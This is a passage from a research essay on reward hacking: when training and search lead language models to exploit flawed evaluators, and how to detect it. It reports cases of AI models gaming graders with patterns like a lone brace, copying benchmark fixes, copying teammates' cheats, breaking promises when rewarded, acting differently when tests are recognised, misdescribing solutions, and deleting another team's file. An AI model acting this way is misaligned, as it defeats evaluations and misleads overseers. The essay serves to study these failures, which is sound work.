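A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point during training. Suppose a model exploits its evaluators on 1% of tasks at one checkpoint and on 14% at a later one. If the rate rose steadily, stopping halfway between the two checkpoints would have kept it to about 7%. If the model found a high-reward exploit only near the end, stopping halfway would have kept the rate at 1%. If the rate reached 30% and then fell after the developer repaired the evaluator, stopping halfway could have left it higher than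 14%.

All three histories fit the same two measurements, but they support opposite decisions about further training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave the shape of the curve to future work. Their four pairs also differ in data, evaluators and other training, so we can't convert each increase into an increase per update.

### Which flaw does training find?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tracked exploitation during training and tried to predict it beforehand. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve mathematics problems. The evaluator was a judge that was given the correct answer and accepted or rejected the model's answer. They used seven different judges, and a separate program, which gave no reward, as the held-out check.

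Many such judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted 14 patterns of this kind on 471 problems.

Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for reasoning models. At each update, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, 256 in total. GRPO makes an answer more probable if it scored above the average of the eight answers to the same problem, and less probable if it scored below. Every run lasted 300 updates, or 76,800 answers.

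GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates. The result, which they call exposure, gives the number of accepted exploits to expect per update at the start of training:

exposure = 256 × (share of answers that use the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

If 4% of the policy's answers use a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is about 6.1. If 0.3% of the answers use another pattern and the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is about 0.7. Training is therefore likely to find the first pattern sooner, even though the second is the judge's worse flaw.

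On its own, the policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. So before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some of these replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they varied its share between sets of runs so that its frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

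The researchers also had to define when exploitation starts. Every ten updates, the policy wrote 200 answers to a separate set of problems. For each pattern, the researchers calculated the share of answers that used it, were wrong and still got past the judge. They defined the onset as the first of two consecutive evaluations in which this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level. The results of the 36 main runs are below.

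| Runs of 300 updates each | Number of runs | Runs with an onset |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns added, hard problems | 21 | 12 |
| Patterns added, easy problems | 12 | 0 |
| No patterns added, hard problems | 3 | 0 |

In all 12 runs with an onset, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only 2.

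There were so many patterns that they made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than a developer would expect in practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern while either frequency or the judge's acceptance rate predicted the other, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six tests. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three.

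A judge's accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. On hard problems, policies with the same starting weights exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

### Accepted exploits or updates?

All of these runs had the same number of updates, so the update count can't explain why only some of them led to exploitation. The number of accepted exploits explains the difference better. Before each onset in the main runs, the evaluator had accepted the pattern between 234 and 804 times, and onset came earlier in proportion to exposure. Ignoring the growth that comes from reinforcement, a pattern that earns two rewards per update needs 200 updates to reach 400 rewards, while one that earns ten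 per update needs 40.

Two checks on the method support the same conclusion. When Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer not in the required format, the policy began to exploit it at update 150, after about 300 accepted answers. They also trained a policy without added patterns against a judge with known weaknesses. That policy produced the patterns only five times in 76,800 answers and did not begin to exploit the judge. At that rate, even if the judge accepted every answer with a pattern, the policy would need about 14,000 updates to have 234 accepted.

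But the number of accepted exploits doesn't explain the results on easy problems. Some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on these problems, enough to collect 800 rewards in about 85 updates at the starting rate, yet exploitation never became common. This is because GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average for the same problem. Early in training, the judges with serious weaknesses accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. A brace that is accepted 63% of the time does far better than the average answer to a hard problem but no better than the average answer to an easy one, so GRPO has little or nothing to reinforce on easy problems.

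The size of the reward also differs. If a judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted answer a weight of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An exploit has a weight of 2.47 when it is the only accepted answer in its group and 0.35 when it is one of seven. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard set of problems as on the other set. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole reason. This resembles AlphaEvolve's puzzle with the three guards, where exploitation took over once honest answers had stopped earning a higher score.

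The number of accepted exploits, weighted by how much each one improves on the policy's other answers, is therefore a better predictor than the update count, but it is much harder to obtain. The evaluator can't identify these exploits because it has accepted them, so counting them requires a held-out check. Predicting them before training requires a list of patterns to look for. Lyu and colleagues had such a list from earlier research, but a larger model may well find exploits that aren't on any list.

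Exposure also predicts only which exploit appears first. In four two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern that was more frequent but that the judge accepted less often. In three of those runs, the other pattern had replaced it by update 300. Once nearly every answer in a group uses the same exploit, GRPO favours whichever alternative the judge accepts more often. More updates can therefore change which flaw a policy exploits long after it has started exploiting one.

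### Learning what the evaluator rewards

In these runs, a policy could only learn exploits it had already produced by chance. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its evaluator rewards and then doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its evaluator and bases its behaviour on what it believes the evaluator rewards. Their study, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking at several points in the training of OpenAI's o3.

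Reward-seeking and exploitation can occur separately. A small policy that has learned to exploit a judge by answering with a brace may have no representation of the judge. A reward-seeking model with a sound evaluator doesn't exploit it, because it has to do the work to get a high score. But such a model may exploit an unfamiliar evaluator at the first opportunity, without having learned from hundreds of accepted exploits.

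As long as the evaluator rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one produce the same outputs. Højmark and colleagues told them apart by changing what the model believes. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of the model on different sets. In one set, the evaluator prefers one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership or the users prefer the opposite; in the other, these preferences are swapped. The more closely each copy's behaviour follows the evaluator's preference as described in its documents, the more reward-seeking the model is.

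The first tests covered coding habits that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later o3 checkpoints chose the evaluator's preferred style more often than earlier ones, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents contrasted users' preferences with those of OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the evaluator, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

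In another test, which involved honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Evaluator said to reward finishing the task | Evaluator said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise more often than the early one when it believed that breaking it would be rewarded, and less often when it believed that honesty would be. More training had made its honesty depend more on what it believed the evaluator would reward. Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate.

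Some signs of reward-seeking that are easier to see barely changed. On Højmark and colleagues' own tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the evaluator in 30% and 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% and 42%. A developer who read only the transcripts would probably have missed most of the difference that showed up in the promise test.

All these checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues still expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because paying attention to the evaluator's preferences scores well almost everywhere.

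What the training rewards also matters. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the evaluator's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Rewarding exploitation may therefore make a model more reward-seeking in general, including towards evaluators it has never exploited.

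### Recent models that rarely cheat

Several of the newest models are among the least likely to cheat, which suggests that more reinforcement learning does not always lead to more exploitation. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. The table combines results from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

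| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than exploiting an evaluator. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are also imprecise, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for any plausible error to explain.

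The table doesn't show how many updates each model received, and companies seldom publish that number. But Gemini 3.8 Flash probably didn't have many times more reinforcement learning than GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic probably didn't cut back sharply between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Differences in what the companies' training rewards and penalises are a more likely explanation.

A low rate on a test might also mean that the model recognises the test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when one line was added at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%).

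peralice spent a few days on this, using one environment, and describes the work as very tentative. The line could have hinted that shortcuts weren't welcome, much as an explicit prohibition did in Chen and colleagues' Kaggle experiment. Its effect also fits reward-seeking, if the model expects whoever runs a behaviour benchmark to reward honesty. On a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's test. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to spot because the model misdescribed its solutions, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for errors.

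In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal states of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantial choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the influence makes the model behave better or worse.

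Suppose Gray Swan's scenarios are as recognisable as a prompt that announces a benchmark, and that Fable 5.2 would cheat about five times as often if it didn't recognise them, as in peralice's environment. Its rate would then be about 20% instead of 4.1%, which is still well under half the rate of Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. So test recognition could explain part of the low rates, but probably not most of the difference between models.

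Task difficulty also matters. Thaman ran a harder version of each task, which kept the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from zero to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be conclusive by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the harder tasks.

### Comparing models by their updates

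Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the evaluator rewards, which can include admitting that a task is impossible. If a developer notices an exploit during training and repairs the evaluator or penalises the exploit, further training may lower the rate of exploitation.

One of the judges in Lyu and colleagues' runs, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of problems. Policies trained against it had the same starting weights, problems and number of updates (300) as those trained against the other judges, but none learned to exploit it. When the researchers blocked only the pattern that a policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another instead, starting just 10 or 20 updates later than before.

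Within a single run, each further update brings the onset of exploitation closer if the evaluator stays the same, honest answers seldom succeed, and the policy already produces an exploit that the evaluator accepts. A developer extending a familiar training recipe can also treat the number of updates as a rough warning, since exploitation rose in all four of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs and reward-seeking rose over o3's training. But updates have no standard size and evaluators differ between companies, so knowing only that one company's model had twice as many updates as another's is no good reason to expect it to exploit its evaluators more.

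## When does little search exploit an evaluator, and heavy search not?

Some exploits are so easy that a model can produce one on its first attempt, and some evaluators are so reliable that even an enormous search finds nothing to exploit. In both cases, the amount of search is a misleading sign of whether the output exploits its evaluator.

### Does longer reasoning lead to more exploitation?

In one setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tell the model in the prompt which wrong answer to a multiple-choice question the grader will reward most. The model exploits the grader by choosing a single letter. In another setting, a model has to summarize three articles, but one of the files is empty. The checking program accepts any text of 200 to 500 characters as a summary, so the model can pass by inventing a summary of the empty file.

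The researchers tested whether models exploit their evaluator more when they reason for longer. They ran six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at low and high reasoning effort. The two levels were 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the developers' own "low" and "high" settings for the others.

All six models exploited more at high effort, although the error bars overlapped in three cases. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so effort probably has a small effect on average. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models. But every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales setting, for example, more reasoning made the Claude models record invalid sales less often, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often.

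The researchers also ran the two Claude models with no reasoning, and both exploited at their highest or joint-highest rates. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had expected that reasoning could either reduce exploitation, by letting a model reconsider a first impulse to exploit, or increase it, by giving the model time to plan. Both effects could occur in the same model, and then neither a short nor a long reasoning text would be reassuring.

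### Answers that pass too soon

If exploiting is easier than solving, then unusually little work could itself be a warning sign. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector on this premise, which is the opposite of the idea that heavy search is suspicious. They couldn't simply measure the length of the reasoning, because a model that already has the answer may still write pages of plausible working. Their method, TRACE, measures how early in the reasoning the model could already have passed:

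1. Take a response that got the reward, and cut its reasoning off at several points.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. On mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers per cut.
3. Calculate the average score that the evaluator gives at each cut.
4. Plot these scores against the share of the reasoning that was left, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

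Suppose a model solving a problem honestly has a 10% chance of passing if its reasoning is cut off before the 80% mark, and always passes if it is cut off later. The area under the curve of pass rate against the fraction of reasoning completed is then 0.28. If a model has copied a leaked answer and would pass 90% of the time wherever its reasoning is cut off, the area is 0.90.

Wang and colleagues trained small models on tasks with planted flaws. In the math tasks, either the problem's ID number was the correct answer or the evaluator accepted any negative number. In the coding tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the evaluator accepted any program containing the word "else". They compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of exploitation. They scored both detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most exploits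 and raises few false alarms.

In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader scored less than 0.1. Over their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues report that TRACE outscored the strongest reader by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in coding.

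They also compared training runs with and without a planted flaw. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence changed in much the same way in both, so a developer could not have used either measure to tell which model was exploiting its evaluator. The TRACE score rose sharply in the run with the flaw and stayed flat in the other.

Search could still have played a part, because the models had learned to use the flaws over many updates. TRACE measures how little work the exploit takes after that learning.

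TRACE has trouble detecting the exploits that need the least reasoning. If a model already exploits the evaluator before reinforcement learning, its average TRACE score starts too high, and later exploits may not exceed it. One 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip its reasoning, which left TRACE nothing to cut short. Wang and colleagues also expect that if developers penalised high TRACE scores in training, models would learn exploits that pass only at the end of their reasoning.

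### Looking up the answer

Coding benchmarks often use real bugs from public software projects. The projects' developers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent with access to the web or to the project's history may be able to look up the fix instead of working it out. That could be an excellent result for a user with a broken program, but it exploits a benchmark meant to measure whether the agent can work out the fix.

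In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used a second model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix. It found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%. The study doesn't compare the lengths of copied and honest attempts, but in one example, once the agent had located the right entry in the history, it needed only one command to read the fix and another to apply it.

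When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Copied fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered it by only 14. The model could probably have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself, so it wasn't copying only after its own attempts had failed.

Cursor ran a similar comparison on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how many points each model lost under the restrictions.

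| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | not listed | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | not listed |

The losses measure copying only roughly, and differences of a point or two may be noise. Losses tend to be largest at the top levels of effort, but both Claude models lost more at low effort than at medium. The model mattered at least as much as effort. At maximum effort, the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points and Opus 4.8 lost 9.1.

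### Copying a teammate

An agent can also get an exploit from another agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests. In most of the experiments, the agents used the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and could take up to 20 actions.

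Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Every agent had the same limit on its search.

Agents might get a method from the record, permission to cheat, or both. Having a method helped, since 12 of 60 lone agents cheated when shown a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, compared with 4 of 60 who weren't shown one. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted had a larger effect, even without an example to copy. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

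Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so most of the rise came from contact with cheaters rather than from longer searches. Counting only an agent's own steps therefore misses the work another agent did to find the exploit.

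Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Heavy search with an exact check

An RSA challenge number is the product of two large prime numbers, and the task is to find them. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's Claude, which adapted existing factoring software to graphics processors. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026).

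Weis (2026), *RSA-896*, prints the two 135-digit factors, and anyone can multiply them on a computer in a fraction of a second. If the product is right, the amount of computation used to find the factors is no reason to doubt them. Claude, like Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, wrote code for graphics processors. A kernel that did nothing could pass Sakana's check, but here it would have produced no factors.

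Even this check works only if the task is stated completely. The numbers 1 and RSA-896 also multiply to RSA-896, so the check has to exclude 1. A weaker check that compared only the last three digits would accept 919 and 489, because their product is 449,391 and RSA-896 ends in 391. Finding that exploit takes a few seconds, compared with 30 GPU-years for the real factors.

Mathematical proofs can have a similarly strict evaluator. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version, as it explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

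OpenAI has described the scale of its search more fully for an earlier result, its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. It used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Thakker's *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (2026) reports that the verification in Lean took 17 hours. If a human referee judged thousands of attempts, a wrong one might be persuasive enough to pass. Persuasiveness has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof, so the failed attempts don't make the successful one less trustworthy.

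The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let the kernel accept an invalid proof. But even a very long search is unlikely to find a sufficiently rare bug unless an agent deliberately looks for it.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what its author intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every function with two properties, but defines the second incorrectly, so no function can have both. The statement is then true because it applies to no function. Its proof may take only a few lines, and Lean will correctly accept it.

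A statement can also be sound but cover less than readers assume. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code. According to an estimate in the Xena post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so this isn't exploitation, but it can mislead someone who reads only that a paper comes with Lean code.

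OpenAI's later work on four-dimensional spheres is similarly divided between a Lean proof and the accompanying papers. The Lean proof establishes one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers also state that there are infinitely many such counterexamples.

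Three of the October papers were retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence for the value of Lean, because if retractions were unrelated to Lean code, three independent retractions would all be of papers without it about one time in six.

More search doesn't make a slip in a formal statement more likely, and it can make the accepted proofs more trustworthy on average. Suppose someone writes formal versions of 4,000 open problems, and 1% contain a slip that makes them easy to prove. A short search proves all 40 faulty statements and 1% of the sound ones, also about 40, so half of the accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem. A longer search can add only genuine proofs, because the short one already proved every faulty statement. If it proves 10% of the sound statements, or 396, the faulty share drops to 9%.

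The second success rate is realistic. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, fully or in part, using an average of about three hours of computing per result. It adds that, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Someone has to check this match however long the search was.

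### When the length of the search matters

More search makes exploitation more likely when the search can reach a flaw in the evaluator, outputs that exploit the flaw score at least as well as the honest outputs it finds, and these exploits are rare enough that a short search would probably miss them. The table shows the chance that best-of-n returns an exploit, calculated with the rare-flaw formula and assuming that exploits always get the top score.

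| How often the base policy exploits the flaw | 1 draw | 1,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once in a thousand | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Once in a billion | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that have seen a teammate's cheat accepted are similar to the case in the first row, since nearly all of them exploit the test within a few steps. Multiplying two factors greater than 1 belongs in the last row. The length of the search matters most in the second row. AlphaEvolve's numerical loopholes probably belong there too, since the system found them only eventually.

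The same flaw can take little or heavy search to exploit, depending on how hard it is to use. Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answers in their mathematics prompts with short calculations, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12, and varied the number of steps. With the plain answer, the model earned nearly the full reward after a few updates. Each additional step delayed this, so a developer who stopped training early would have seen much less exploitation with the harder hints. But with enough updates, the model earned nearly the full reward in every version.

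## How much does the amount of search say about one particular output?

Developers often have to decide whether to trust a single output, but most of the evidence so far concerns rates across many outputs. Longer searches return more exploits on average if exploits rank near the top. But with best-of-n on a fixed prompt, a program that won a search through a thousand candidates with a score of 95 out of 100 is no more suspect than one that won a search through ten with the same score.

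### Why n cancels out

Best-of-n multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. For continuous scores, the factor is n × F(s)^(n − 1), where s is the output's score and F(s) is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. This formula, from *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, is the one that led to the KL divergence earlier. Suppose the base policy writes exploits with score s at a rate e, and other outputs with the same score at a rate h. Best-of-n multiplies both rates by the same factor, so exploits still make up e/(e + h) of the selected outputs with that score, whatever n is.

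The result also holds when only a few scores are possible. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner has score s with probability F(s)^n minus the nth power of the share of outputs that score below s. If the search picks at random among tied candidates, this probability splits between exploits and honest outputs in the same proportions as among the base policy's outputs with score s.

In an invented example, 1% of the base policy's outputs score 95 and 0.1% score 99. Of the outputs that score 95, 10% exploit the evaluator, compared with 80% of those that score 99. All other outputs score below 95, and none of them exploit the evaluator.

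| Candidates | Winner scores 95 | Winner scores 99 | Exploits among all winners | Exploits among winners that score 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 54.3% | 10% |

The overall rate of exploitation rises steeply with the amount of search because longer searches return more outputs that score 99. A developer who knows only that an output won a search through a thousand candidates should therefore be worried, but one who also knows that it scored 95 can ignore the number of candidates.

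The same is true of an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The policy with the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the base model multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential function of its score, so this factor also cancels when two outputs have the same score. Actual training may not reach that policy. It adjusts weights that affect many outputs at once, and may make an exploit much more probable while hardly changing the probability of an honest output with the same score.

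### Dawid's selection paradox

Statisticians have debated a similar result since 1994, when Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesian inference does not adjust for selection. Once a Bayesian has taken the data into account, their conclusion about a quantity is the same whether someone chose that quantity in advance or because it looked impressive.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with simulated drug trials. Each trial measured ten drugs whose true effects came from a standard normal distribution, with a measurement error of variance 4. In theory, a drug's expected true effect is a fifth of its measured effect. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 trials and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The estimated fraction was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners' measurements were higher and so overstated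 the true effects by more, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but the right correction didn't depend on how many drugs they had beaten.

Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that someone who knows the distribution of true effects already has as much information as perfect measurements of thousands of drugs would provide, so measurements of nine other drugs tell them nothing more.

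He also describes a case where selection does matter. A researcher takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average. A developer would do the same by running an inconsistent judge ten times on one output and keeping the best score. If true values and judging errors are both standard normal, a score of 3 from a single evaluation implies an expected true value of 1.5. If 3 is the highest of ten evaluations of the same output, the expected true value is only about 1.1. So it is useful to know how many times the judge scored each output, even when the number of candidates isn't useful.

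The other drugs' results also affect the estimate for the top drug if the drugs belong to a class whose average effect is unknown. In one of Senn's examples, the top drug measures 3, the others average 1, and the error variance is one half. Ignoring the others gives an estimate of 2 for the top drug. If there are 100 drugs and all are assumed to have the same true effect, the estimate falls to about 1.0. Under other assumptions about how much the drugs in a class differ, the estimate stays at 2 or rises. Dawid warned, in a comment that the philosopher Deborah Mayo passed on below Senn's post, that selecting the most extreme result can make Bayesian conclusions far more sensitive to such assumptions.

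### When n does carry information

The cancellation holds only if the developer knows what a score implies about an output and the candidates are independent. If either condition fails, n can be informative.

If a developer takes scores at face value, a longer search (a larger n) predicts a larger mistake. But the developer could avoid the mistake without knowing n by correcting the scores, as Smith and Winkler recommend.

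More often, nobody knows how reliable the highest scores are. Suppose a developer has checked the evaluator on 500 outputs from the base policy. If there are no ties, the winner of a new search through n candidates outscores all 500 with probability n/(n + 500), which is 2% for ten candidates and 67% for a thousand. A long search is therefore likely to end with a score higher than any the developer has checked. Comparing the winner's score with the 500 would show directly whether it has.

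A long search can also make a high score less suspicious. Suppose the model produces an honest output with an exceptional score once in 100,000 attempts. There is a one in ten chance that the evaluator has a flaw, in which case one attempt in a thousand exploits it and gets the same score. Now suppose a search returns an output with that score:

| Candidates | Chance that the output is an exploit |
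|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% |

An exceptional score on the first attempt would be very unlikely if the evaluator had no flaw. After a million attempts, the developer should expect such a score whether or not the evaluator has a flaw, so it is no longer evidence of one.

The candidates aren't independent when the search learns from feedback. Suppose a test program prints the right answer to each test case a submission fails, and an agent stores those answers for its next attempt. A perfect score on the first submission can't have come from stored answers, but a perfect score on a later submission might have.

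### A pass after fifty failures

The task's difficulty is often unknown too. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are easy for a model and half are hard. Each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 0.1% chance on a hard one. On both kinds of task, another 1% of attempts are wrong but pass the tests. The developer can't tell which tasks are hard, and runs the model on every task until an attempt passes.

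| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the task is hard, given the failures | Chance that the passing answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 75% | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 33% |
| 20 | 99% | 76% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Fifty failures before a pass are evidence that the task is hard, because an easy task would almost certainly have produced a pass by then. The tests are no weaker on the fifty-first attempt than on the first, and the attempts aren't designed to fool them. If the developer already knew the task's difficulty, the failures would add no information, because a passing output is wrong about 5% of the time on an easy task and about 91% of the time on a hard one, regardless of how many attempts came before.

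The number of failed attempts is much more informative than the number of attempts allowed. If the developer knows only that the model had up to 51 attempts and that one passed, the chance that the passing output is wrong is 31%. That figure combines easy tasks, where an attempt passed almost at once, with hard ones, where an attempt passed only after many failures.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They drew 200 programs per task from several models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted the first program that passed the original unit tests, then checked it against a much larger held-out set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solved most of the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes came mainly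 from the hard ones, where false positives were more likely. The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

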